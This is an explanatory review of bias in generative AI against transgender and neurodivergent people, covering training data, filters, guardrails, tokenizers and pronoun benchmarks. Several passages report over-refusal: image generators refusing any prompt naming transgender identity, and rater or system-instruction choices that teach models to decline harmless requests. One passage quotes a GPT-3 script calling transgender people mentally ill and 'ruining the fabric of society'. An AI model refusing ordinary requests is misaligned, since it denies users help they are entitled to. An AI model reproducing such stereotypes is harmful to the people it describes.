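# Bias in generative AI against transgender and neurodivergent people, and training choices that might reduce it

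## The two groups, the kinds of harm, and how generative models are trained

Generative AI systems produce text or images in response to a written request, called a prompt. They learn to do this from very large collections of human writing and pictures, and they also pick up how people habitually describe one another. Researchers call a system biased when what it learned, or something a developer did later, makes it portray or serve one group worse than another. For transgender and neurodivergent people, the problem starts in the training data, because much of the writing about them is by other people, such as doctors, relatives and people campaigning against them.

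### Who the groups are

A transgender person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth, while a cisgender person's gender identity matches it. Nonbinary people have a gender identity that is not exclusively man or woman. Many, but not all, also call themselves transgender, so a survey's answer options can affect how they are counted. Some nonbinary people use neopronouns, which are newer third-person pronouns such as xe/xem. Misgendering means referring to someone with pronouns or gendered words that do not match their stated gender.

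A neurodivergent person's mind works differently from what is considered typical, as in autism, ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) or dyslexia. The opposite is neurotypical. Le (2024), in *I Am Human, Just Like You*, credits the autistic activist Kassiane Asasumasu with coining "neurodivergent" and traces the wider idea of neurodiversity to the autism rights movement of the late 1990s. The word can also cover epilepsy and brain injury, but Le points out that most of the research is on autism and ADHD. Findings about "neurodivergent people" are therefore often about autistic people in particular.

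Members of both groups disagree about terms. For example, some people prefer "autistic person" and others prefer "person with autism". Le prefers the first form but warns against assuming that others do. Patient Care Online (2025), reporting on a survey of neurodivergent adults, notes that earlier studies, mostly on autism and dyslexia, often found a preference for the "autistic person" form. A chatbot that corrects users from either form to the other will be wrong for some of them.

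### A shared history of medical classification

Psychiatry has classed both groups as disordered. In 2013 the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria" (*Gender Dysphoria and Autism Spectrum Disorders*). The newer term refers to distress over the mismatch between identity and recorded sex, and not every transgender person feels that distress. The current international classification, ICD-11, uses "gender incongruence". Clementi (2024) uses both terms in *Concurrent Gender Dysphoria/Incongruence and Autism Spectrum Disorder, a literature review*.

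Old diagnostic labels stay in medical records after the manuals change. *Mental and Physical Health Among Danish Transgender Persons Compared With Cisgender Persons* (Glintborg, Møller and colleagues, 2025) had to identify transgender people in Danish hospital records using a code labelled "transsexual, gender identity disorder". It could add a more neutral code, for contact about a "gender identity condition", only from 2018.

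Both manuals still classify autism as a disorder. The neurodiversity movement objects to the medical model of disability, which locates an impairment in the individual and looks for a cure. The movement's advocates turned to the social model, in which people are disabled mainly by a society that fails to accommodate them. Le reports complaints that the medical model is too negative and that the social model overlooks traits that are painful or disabling in any environment. Le thinks the choice between the two models is a false one.

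Much technical research has nonetheless made the choice. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reviewed studies of robots built for autistic people and found the medical model the most common. Most of the older works those studies cite date from a period when deficit theories dominated the field. Research on both autism and gender is somewhat better. *Research methods at the intersection of gender diversity and autism* (Mittertreiner, Ng-Cordell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 84 studies published between 2018 and 2023 and found a shift away from treating either as pathology. But revising a manual does not remove earlier papers from the web, where developers collect text.

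### How far the groups overlap

The two groups also overlap. The best-known figures come from *Elevated rates of autism, other neurodevelopmental and psychiatric diagnoses, and autistic traits* (Warrier, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020), which analyzed five datasets covering 641,860 people. Adjusted for age and education, the odds of an autism diagnosis were 3.03 to 6.36 times as high among transgender and gender-diverse people as among cisgender people. In the largest dataset, 668 of 2,811 transgender respondents (24%) reported a diagnosis, compared with 27,251 of 511,289 cisgender respondents (5.3%).

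Neither percentage is a population rate, because the respondents had filled in a questionnaire that accompanied a British television documentary about autism. That is presumably why even the cisgender respondents reported autism at several times the usual 1–2%. The form offered "Transgender" as an alternative to "Male" and "Female", so a transgender man who ticked "Male" counted as cisgender. The lowest figure in the range, 3.03, comes from a cohort with so few relevant cases that its margin of error runs from 0.72 to 12.76, which is compatible with no difference. Odds ratios also exaggerate the difference in rates when a condition is common in the sample. Here, 24% is about four and a half times 5.3%, while the unadjusted odds ratio for the same people is 5.53. The result is still hard to dismiss, because researchers recruited the five samples in quite different ways, two of them for purposes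 unrelated to autism, and the difference ran in the same direction in all five.

An earlier and much smaller study, by Pasterski, Gilligan and Curtis in 2014, is weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests. They gave the Autism Quotient, a self-report questionnaire, to 91 adults at a gender clinic. *Autism trait prevalence in treatment seeking adolescents and adults* reports that 5.5% of them (five people) scored in the range that suggests autism, and that the control group was 840 university students. That percentage is higher than the 0.5–2% of the general population who have an autism diagnosis, but a high score is not a diagnosis, and according to *Autistic Traits in Treatment-Seeking Transgender Adults* the total scores of the transgender and control groups did not differ.

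*Links between gender diversity and autism traits* (Kallitsounaki, Williams and Fysh, 2026) gives a further reason for caution about questionnaires. It compared 104 transgender and 104 cisgender adults, none of them autistic. The transgender group scored higher on the Autism Quotient, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for emotional distress and alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Both are common among transgender people and raise scores on the test.

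Studies of recorded diagnoses avoid that objection. Glintborg and colleagues matched 3,812 transgender people with 38,120 cisgender controls and counted hospital diagnoses in the preceding five years. Among transgender people recorded female at birth, 9.4% had a diagnosis in the category that includes autism, compared with 0.8% of cisgender women. Among those recorded male at birth, 8.5% did, compared with 1.0% of cisgender men. The transgender people in this study had sought care at a gender center, which many transgender people never do. *The Intersection of Autism and Gender Diversity in the Canadian Clinical Context* (Pascoe, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) found that 6.3% of 1,843 adults at a Toronto clinic had an autism diagnosis on file at referral. Pascoe and colleagues think this figure is too low, because assessments are hard to get and some patients hide their autism for fear of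 how it will affect their case. The overlap is real, but its size is unsettled. *Autism Spectrum Disorder and Gender Dysphoria/Incongruence* (2022), a meta-analysis, gives a pooled estimate of 11%, with wide variation between studies.

Some people wrongly treat autism as a reason to doubt a person's gender identity. Warrier and colleagues cite a study in which a third of autistic participants had had their gender identity questioned for this reason.

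### Parks's argument about the intersection

Parks (2025) examines that kind of double suspicion in *The ethics of AI at the intersection of transgender identity and neurodivergence*. Parks, a philosophy instructor at Mott and Macomb Community Colleges, observes that AI systems increasingly influence decisions in areas such as healthcare and education, and often inherit historical biases. Transgender people are more likely than other people to be neurodivergent, and medicine has pathologized both identities. Choices in data collection, model training and algorithm design can therefore reproduce or amplify past discrimination against people who belong to both groups. Parks applies this argument to healthcare and language processing. The paper also discusses the January 2025 US executive order on "gender ideology" as a policy that may complicate inclusive design, and makes technical and policy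 recommendations.

This conceptual paper relies on Pasterski for the overlap between the two groups. That is about the weakest evidence available, though the diagnosis studies would support the same premise. The paper's claim that the two biases amplify each other is harder to support. They might just add up, or one might outweigh the other, and testing this would take an audit, a controlled test that changes one detail of a prompt and compares the outputs. The audit would need four versions of each prompt, with a user who is transgender, autistic, both or neither, because a chatbot that treated a user's autism as a reason to doubt their gender would pass separate tests on autism and gender.

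In *A Mask Within the Closet*, McCormick (2026) similarly argues that, in research on people, academic frameworks have lagged behind what queer neurodivergent people report about their own lives.

### Representational and allocative harm

Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, whether by stereotype, insult or omission. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) prompted three image generators with cisgender and non-cisgender identity terms and found that they consistently misrepresented certain non-cisgender identities. In *Prevalence of bias against neurodivergence-related terms in artificial intelligence language models*, Brandsen, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2024) examined 11 encoders, the components that turn words into numbers a model can work with, and found bias against terms for neurodivergent conditions, including autism and ADHD.

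Allocative harm occurs when a system gives a group less of something, such as jobs, care or a working service. If an employer uses a language model to rank applications and it marks down an autistic candidate for mentioning an autism support network, the candidate loses an interview. A transgender user has a smaller loss of the same kind when an image generator refuses any prompt that names their identity. Some developers have adopted such refusals to prevent offensive images, a remedy that a commentator in the AI Incident Database calls "halfhearted".

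The two harms overlap. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (2024) examines online discussions and finds neurodivergent people using language models for mental health support, communication with others, learning and work. When someone relies on a chatbot in these ways, an answer based on a stereotype about autism also gives them bad advice.

### Training a text generator

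A text generator begins as a network of numbers, called weights, that produces nonsense. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program feeds it a huge collection of text, has it predict each next word or word fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right one more likely. The model learns which words tend to follow "autistic" or "transgender", in what sort of document, and with which pronouns, without anyone programming in a definition of either word.

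At this stage, the developer chooses which sources to include and what to filter out. Rules for filtering offensive text are hard to write. Rizvi gives the example of a sentence that is difficult to judge until the surrounding sentences show that it alludes to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. A filter that checks only for forbidden words can miss such a sentence, and it may also discard a support forum because its members discuss their bodies or repeat insults they have received.

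A pretrained model has learned to continue documents, so it does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example answers. The developer chooses who writes the examples and which users appear in them. If no one in the examples uses the pronouns xe/xem, the model can learn them only from the rare instances in its pretraining data. If every example answer to a personal question is long and soothing, a user who wants a short, literal reply may have to ask for it repeatedly. Many developers now take example answers from an existing model, and the new model learns that model's habits too.

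Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better to make a model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. The judges may be paid raters or another model that works from written principles. One common method fits a scoring model to the judgments, then trains the generator to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the generator directly on the pairs. Either way, the developer picks the judges, writes their guidance and decides what happens when they disagree. If one rater in ten finds an answer about autism demeaning and the other nine notice nothing, a majority vote discards that rater's objection. Raters who mark down anything that touches on gender identity can also teach over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they mention a group or topic the model treats as risky.

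Developers often add a round of training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, but there is no similar set of correct answers for how to describe an autistic person.

System instructions are text that the developer, or a company building a product on the model, places before the user's words in every conversation. They don't change the model's weights. Adding an instruction to use whatever pronouns a user states can reduce misgendering, while an instruction to avoid contested social topics may keep a transgender user from getting help with a question about passports. Companies can change these instructions quickly, so two tests of the same chatbot a month apart may have been run under different instructions.

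### Training an image generator

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions. In the widely used diffusion method, the training program adds noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. The trained model starts from pure noise and works toward a picture that fits the prompt. The website aitoolkit.art describes one influential collection, LAION-5B, as five billion uncurated image-text pairs.

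The developer chooses both the pictures and their captions. A web caption is whatever text appeared beside the picture. Developers can instead have another model write new captions describing what is visible. This works well for objects such as a red chair on a lawn, but autism is not visible and gender identity is not reliably visible, so the captioning model must either leave identity out or guess it from appearance.

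Developers filter the data before training, and filter prompts and finished pictures when the model is in use. They also decide how strict the filters are. If much of the imagery labelled "transgender" is pornographic, a strict filter removes most of what the model could have learned about the word, and a lax one means the model learns the word largely from pornography. Some developers then tune the model on people's ratings of its pictures, so it again matters who the judges are. *Whose view of safety?* presents a dataset of ratings on 1,000 prompts from a deliberately varied pool of people, on the premise that their values will often conflict.

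Many products also use a language model, following the developer's instructions, to expand a user's short prompt into a detailed one for the image model. Given "an autistic woman at work", the language model might add headphones and a downcast gaze, or remove the word "autistic". Users seldom see the rewritten prompt, and an outside tester who gets a stereotyped picture often cannot tell which component introduced the stereotype.

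## What training data contain and what filters remove

Training data can bias a model against transgender and neurodivergent people in three ways. Outsiders write much of the text about both groups, much of that text is clinical or political, and the filters developers apply to web pages delete some of what the groups write about themselves. Researchers have studied the filters most closely. There is less evidence on authorship and context, partly because a web page rarely shows who wrote it.

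### Who writes the text

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a collection of English web pages that developers used to train several early language models. They did not try to identify minority authors, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable, but they ranked websites by how much text each contributed. Google's patent archive ranked first, and the top 25 also included Wikipedia, large newspapers and the academic publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer. In newspapers and journals, transgender and autistic people are more often the subject than the author. But the ranking can't show what share of sentences about autism comes from these sources, because blogs and forums are spread across millions of smaller sites.

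Rizvi's review of robot research gives some idea of what the academic part of the training data contains. Most of the studies left autistic people out of the design stage, nearly a fifth left out their perspectives at every stage, and most aimed to provide treatment. Robot research is a small field and other fields may do better, but a model trained on these papers would learn about autistic people mainly as recipients of therapy.

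Pronouns show the shortage of text about nonbinary people. Zhou's *Queer Bias in Natural Language Processing* cites counts from English Wikipedia of about 15 million uses of "he", 4.8 million of "she", 7,400 of "ze" and 4,500 of "xe". Most of the uses of "xe" refer to an organization named Xe. "They" appears 4.9 million times, mostly as a plural.

Zhou also describes a script that the language model GPT-3 generated for a 24-hour Twitch stream. The script linked being transgender to mental illness and suggested that transgender people are "ruining the fabric of society", combining the clinical and political framings. A single script can't show which training documents were responsible. Zhou argues more generally that filtering adds to the effect of authorship, because when filters remove queer people's own writing at a higher rate, other people's accounts make up more of what remains.

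### The C4 blocklist

C4's creators started from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among other steps, they deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. The list contains slurs and "porn", but also "sex", so this filter would have removed a page that defined "transgender" by reference to the sex recorded at birth.

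Dodge and colleagues compared versions of the collection with and without the blocklist filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), but 42 billion of 198 billion words and punctuation marks (21%). The deleted pages were much longer than average, presumably because a long article or discussion thread is more likely to include a listed word.

The researchers sorted 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care. The researchers also searched for 22 patterns of identity words and found that pages mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be deleted. They read a random sample of 50 deleted pages mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor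 sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

Those percentages also mean that most of the sampled pages were offensive or sexual, though they are often cited as proof that the list was indiscriminate. A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. The search patterns included "transgender" and "nonbinary", but the hand check covered only "lesbian" and "gay". No pattern covered disability, so the audit provides no evidence about autistic people. It does show how badly a word list can work for a community whose everyday vocabulary its compilers did not anticipate. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English, compared with 6.2% of pages in White-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web data.

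### Filters since C4

Models trained on C4, such as T5 and the Switch Transformer, are long superseded, and developers have since added other kinds of filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models. The developers of Qwen, Gemma and OLMo used toxicity classifiers, which are models that score text for abusiveness. Gemma's developers also used rules, and Falcon's combined rules with a list of blocked web addresses. For ten models or model families, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, the survey found no mention of a harm filter, though their developers may have used one. The newest models in the survey date from late 2024, and developers were by then disclosing less than before, so outsiders know little about the filters behind the leading models of 2026.

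Filters that block web addresses can remove a community's writing without assessing individual pages. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a web collection whose adult-content filter used a list of about 3.7 million entries, maintained mainly for controlling internet access in schools. The list covers pornographic sites and sites where users might post adult material, including several social networks. The filter would therefore also remove posts by a support group that meets on one of those networks.

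Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran seven filters on sentences that name men and women, taken from an August 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The old C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men, while three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of either. "Quality" filters, which keep pages that resemble approved text, removed far more. One that used pages shared on Reddit as its approved text removed 33.1% of the sentences naming Western women and 44.6% of those naming Western men. Quality filters may therefore matter more than the harm filters that attract most of the criticism, and the direction of the gender gap depends on the filter. The experiment did not cover transgender or disabled people. It is not known whether quality filters would keep a personal essay by an autistic writer, and their effect on such writing may matter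 more than the blocklist's.

The most direct evidence on transgender people comes from Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. The text again came from the August 2024 snapshot, and they compared sentences mentioning transgender people with sentences mentioning cisgender people.

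| System | Type | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | Pretraining filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase slur list | Pretraining filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Every sentence in the comparison had triggered at least one of the four pretraining filters, so 76.8% is the share of flagged sentences about transgender people that the C4 blocklist flagged. The share of all sentences about transgender people that the blocklist would delete is lower, perhaps much lower. The slur list flags fewer of the sentences in the comparison because it lacks the vocabulary people use against transgender people. A developer who used both lists could delete a harmless page about transition and keep an insulting one.

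Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept praised a drag queen character as a likely stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera. The error rate on ordinary web text could be quite different, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed and only two students judged it. The study covered gender and regional origin, but not disability.

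### How a classifier learns to flag a mention

Toxicity classifiers can delete harmless pages, as word lists do, although they are meant to be more accurate because they learn from examples. Developers collect online comments, pay people to label each one as toxic or not, and train a model to predict the labels. Suppose 5% of all comments in the training set are toxic, but 40% of those containing "transgender" are, because people often used the word to attack someone. The classifier will then tend to give text a higher toxicity score when it contains the word. In a long paragraph, other words may outweigh it. "I am a transgender woman" has few other words, so this harmless sentence can score above the threshold for deletion.

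The same can happen with "autistic", which some people use as an insult. HateBERT, one of the filters in the 2026 audit, is especially prone to this problem because its developers trained it on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse, where a group's name is unlikely to appear in a friendly context.

Zhou describes a test for this fault in which researchers insert a range of identity terms into harmless sentences, such as "I am queer", and into hateful ones, and check whether the classifier can tell them apart. Zhou also cites a study in which automated moderation systems rated drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. That result probably has a second cause. Drag queens, like many queer people, use words among themselves that would be slurs from a stranger, and a rater who doesn't know who wrote a comment may label it toxic. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits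 Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) examines this problem, and Stranisci and colleagues cite its finding that detectors perform worst on texts written by the communities they are meant to protect.

Large language models now do some of this moderation. In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested whether four of these models could identify subtle ableism against autistic people. They point out that moderation lets a model amplify some perspectives and suppress others. Better labels are hard to get, as Rizvi found when building a dataset of Reddit sentences for this purpose. A preliminary study checked whether annotators agreed with their own earlier labels, and the scores showed how difficult the task was.

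Stranisci and colleagues found only partial improvement in guardrails built on large language models, which can take a whole sentence into account. They measured agreement between systems on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard both scored about 0.50 with the C4 blocklist, and Llama Guard scored 0.25. Some of that agreement must be correct, since the list does catch pornography, but it is a lot of overlap with a list that ignores context.

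### How tokenizers split neopronouns

Rare words cause problems even when the filters leave them in the data. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds that vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. Common words such as "her" become single pieces early on, while rare words may stay split into several.

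T5's tokenizer splits the word "sex" into "s" and "ex" because its English vocabulary came from pages filtered with the C4 blocklist, which left no pages containing that word.

In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) examined how the method tokenizes pronouns. It handles the forms of "he" and "xe" as follows.

| Form | he | xe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("___ left") | he | xe |
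| Object ("I called ___") | him | x + em |
| Possessive before a noun ("___ book") | his | x + ir |
| Possessive alone ("it is ___") | his | x + irs |
| Reflexive | him + self | x + ir + self |

The forms of "he" take 1.2 fragments on average, and those of "xe" take 2. To write "xir book", the model has to produce "x" and then "ir". Neither fragment means anything like "belonging to this person", and both occur in many unrelated words. The model uses the same representation of "ir" for all of those words, so little of what it learns about "ir" concerns pronouns. But "his" has its own representation, which the model learns from millions of sentences that use the word as a possessive.

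Ovalle and colleagues tested the effect on Pythia, a family of small open models. Each test item gave a person's name and pronouns, followed by a sentence with a gap, such as one in which a fan recognizes Casey and asks ___ for an autograph. The model chose from a set of pronouns in the right grammatical form. Across four model sizes, from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, accuracy was 73–97% for "he", 56–76% for "she", and below 1% for "xe".

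The models also made grammatical errors with pronouns. When the researchers had them choose between a correct sentence and versions with a stray word such as "the" or "those" before the pronoun, the models preferred an ungrammatical version for "xe" 85–95% of the time. One Pythia model, asked to continue a passage about someone named Skyler who uses xe/xem, wrote "Xir is the same as Xirself", as if the pronouns were names. Models that made more grammatical errors with a pronoun also more often misgendered people who use it.

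Rare pronouns are both split and poorly learned, so that correlation alone doesn't show that splitting causes the errors. An experiment by Ovalle and colleagues separates these two possible causes better. They further trained the smallest Pythia model on Wikipedia biographies after changing a tenth of the pronouns to "xe" forms. With the original tokenizer, accuracy on "xe" rose from 0.7% to 14.5%. When they gave each form of "xe" its own entry in the vocabulary and trained on the same biographies, it rose to 37.8%. The stray-word error fell to 27% with the new entries but stayed at 89% with the original tokenizer.

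Splitting pronouns therefore does harm, but it explains only part of the problem. When the tokenizer kept pronouns whole, the model still chose the wrong grammatical form of "xe" 57% of the time, only slightly less than the 60% with split pronouns. The subject form "xe" was never split. The models are also small and date from 2023, and newer tokenizers, which often have larger vocabularies, may divide the words differently.

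### Neurodivergence terms in language-model representations

An encoder assigns numbers to a word or sentence, and these can be pictured as an arrow. Words that occur in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions. Brandsen and colleagues used this to look for bias against neurodivergence without asking a model to write anything. *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Kim, Gonzalez Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) lists the 11 models tested, none of which is a current chatbot. Nine are small encoders, mostly of the kind that search engines use to match texts by meaning, such as all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2. The others are GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and an OpenAI model.

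The main measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It uses two sets of target words, for example terms for autism and a set of comparison terms, and two sets of attribute words, for example words for danger and words for safety. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) sets out the calculation. For each target word $w$, one takes its average similarity to the attribute words in set $A$ and subtracts its average similarity to those in set $B$:

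$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The bias score is the sum of $s$ over one set of target words minus the sum over the other set. If "autism" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the danger words and 0.20 to the safety words, its $s$ is 0.10. If a comparison word has the two averages reversed, its $s$ is −0.10, and the difference of 0.20 between the two words counts as bias against autism.

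Brandsen and colleagues used target words for autism, ADHD, schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and other conditions, and attribute words for danger, disease, badness and other negative ideas. The associations varied between the 11 models but were generally strong on average. Kim and colleagues report that the associations were strongest in the tests for slurs, violence and obsessiveness.

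Some of these results are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. "Schizophrenia" should be close to "disease" in any model trained on medical text, and "obsessive" is part of the name of one of the conditions. The result on honesty is harder to explain in this way. On average, the models associated autism terms negatively with words for honesty, although many people regard honesty as a strength of autistic people. If the models simply reflected what autistic people and those who know them tend to say, one would expect a positive association.

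A second test scored whole sentences. Many sentences about disability, including "I have autism" and "I have epilepsy", had stronger negative associations than "I am a bank robber". But these sentences differ in form as well as topic. "I have autism" has the same form as "I have cancer" and thousands of other sentences about illness, which are negative because illness is unpleasant, not because the writer despises people who are ill. The result could therefore reflect an association with misfortune rather than crime, though the neurodiversity movement objects to autism being treated as a misfortune.

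WEAT is also known to be unreliable for rare words. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022) traced an apparent anti-Black bias entirely to the frequency of the names in the test, because word representations tend to group rare words with negative ones. If terms for neurodivergent conditions are rarer than the comparison terms, rarity could account for part of Brandsen and colleagues' scores too. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which extended the test to sentences, warns that the test can confirm a bias, but a low score does not show that a model has none.

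### From the data to the answers

Dodge and colleagues came closest to linking skewed data to skewed answers from a model, though they studied ethnicity. They gave UnifiedQA, a version of T5, 294,000 questions that each made it choose between people of two ethnicities. One described an Arab and a Jewish woman who took classes together and asked which of them drove badly. The model's answers tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arab people. In C4, T5's pretraining data, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

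The two skews run in the same direction, but Dodge and colleagues state that they have not shown that one caused the other. A gap of 7.5 percentage points in word counts also does not predict how many answers will be biased. The gap varied by source, from 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles to none in those from Al Jazeera, and a model might reproduce the average or follow whichever source most resembles the prompt. UnifiedQA was also trained further on questions and answers, as every chatbot is, and that can shrink or widen any skew left from pretraining. Experiments that filter or add data can isolate the effect of the data, but researchers have to test a particular model's answers to learn how biased they are.

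## Controlled tests of text generators on transgender and nonbinary people

A researcher can test how a text generator treats someone by stating something about a person in a prompt and checking what the model writes next. Pronouns suit this method well because there is a right answer once the prompt states which ones the person uses.

### Filling in a stated pronoun

Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *Misgendered*, built a benchmark of 3.8 million short items to test whether language models use a person's stated pronouns. Each item gives a name and a set of pronouns, such as Aamari and xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself, followed by a sentence with a gap, such as a request to lend ___ a history book. The benchmark covers "he", "she", "they" and eight neopronouns. It uses 500 American first names, and has ten sentences for each of five grammatical forms. The model scored all eleven pronouns in the grammatical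 form the gap required, and the likeliest counted as its answer, so it couldn't avoid choosing a pronoun by repeating the name.

Across 19 models, none much larger than 7 billion weights, average accuracy was 75.9% for "he" and "she", 34.2% for "they" and 7.7% for neopronouns. Choosing at random among the eleven pronouns would give about 9%. Names also affected which pronouns the models chose, even though the correct ones were stated. The models were almost three times as accurate with masculine pronouns when the name was masculine as when it was feminine. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy on neopronouns to at most 64.7% in the preprint by Hossain and colleagues, but the published conference version gives 45.4%.

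Those models had none of the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on five newer models as they stood in July 2025. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | "he" | "they" | "xe" | "xe", with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 98.2% | 96.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
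| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 94.2% | 71.5% | 97.7% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 24.0% | 46.5% | 92.6% |

GPT-4o scored at least 95% on every neopronoun and Claude 4 Sonnet at least 92%, so the best models of mid-2025 had nearly solved this form of the test. Qwen-Turbo's accuracy still fell from "he" to "they" to "xe". DeepSeek-V3 did worse on "he" than on "xe", which a shortage of text about nonbinary people can't explain. Tang and colleagues suggest that its developers used less English training data, but it probably failed to follow the instructions correctly, which would also explain why examples helped so much. Newer models have replaced all five.

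Tang and colleagues also reversed the task. They gave the models sentences, such as one where Alex is emotional and "xe" cries, and asked whether the person was most likely male, female or nonbinary. GPT-4o gave the expected answer 99% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did so 91% of the time overall, but only 42% of the time when a person with a feminine name used "he", a combination that fits a transgender man who has kept his first name. The expected answers are themselves doubtful, however. Hossain and colleagues warn that nobody can infer a person's gender identity from their pronouns, and a test that accepts only "nonbinary" for "xe" requires that inference.

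### Pronouns in running text

A model has dozens more chances to make a mistake in a story or reference letter than in a sentence with one gap. In *I'm fully who I am*, Ovalle, who also led the tokenizer study described earlier, Jaggers and colleagues (2023) tested running text with 2,880 prompts from a dataset called TANGO. They took sentences from the Nonbinary Wiki, a collaborative reference site, and swapped in different names and pronouns. One prompt describes Casey as an American actor and says "they are known for their roles in film". The model continues the text, and the researchers check whether it keeps using the pronoun in the prompt.

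| Model | "he" and "she" | "they" | "xe", "ey" and "fae" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-Neo | 84% | 37% | 17% |
| OPT | 94% | 47% | 61% |
| ChatGPT (early 2023) | 96% | 95% | 74% |

OPT's 61% is misleading because the model often repeated the prompt, including its pronoun. ChatGPT's large lead over the other three models is real, and it did not treat neopronouns as nouns. The older models wrote "the fae" or "a fae" in 43% of cases where "fae" was the subject, perhaps because "fae" is also a word for fairies.

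The three older models handled "they" better for a stranger, such as "the cellist in my orchestra", than for a named person. In one of them, the share of correct continuations rose from 22% for named people to 67% for strangers. English speakers have used "they" for people they don't know since about the 14th century, so the training data contain plenty of examples. Someone who uses "they" as their own pronoun usually appears in a text by name, and the models did worst with named people.

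Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, extended the TANGO prompts to eleven sets of pronouns and tested 22 models, most of the commercial ones in mid-2024 and a few in May 2025. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest average, 0.75, followed by GPT-4o with 0.73. These are the two models that scored above 90% on nearly everything in the gap-filling test. Continuing a text is harder than filling a gap, but part of the difference in scores comes from the scoring method. Shan and colleagues measured the share of pronouns in each continuation that matched the prompt, so a model lost points for introducing a second character or for using no pronouns at all. Almost half of Gemini 1.5 Pro's continuations had no pronouns, which is stylistically odd but doesn't misgender anyone.

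TANGO's automatic check errs in the other direction, because it looks only at the first pronoun and so misses a model that writes "xe" once and then switches to "he". Its results had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.84 with human judgments, depending on the model. The human judgments also contained errors. The paid annotators mislabelled 45% of the neopronoun items before the researchers trained them and 17% afterwards. None of these scores is a precise rate of misgendering, but a rise from 10% to 74% is too large for scoring errors to explain.

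Shan and colleagues also gave the models openings that mention no gender, such as "My friend is a doctor". No model used a neopronoun. In continuations about jobs, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. The researchers treat the absence of neopronouns as a failure of inclusion. Their fairness score excludes "they" and is highest when a model uses all other sets of pronouns equally often. A model with the top score would use a neopronoun for about four friends in five, which is hard to defend as a goal. More reassuringly, most models' accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers changed the pronouns in 100 mathematics problems.

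### What models write after a disclosure

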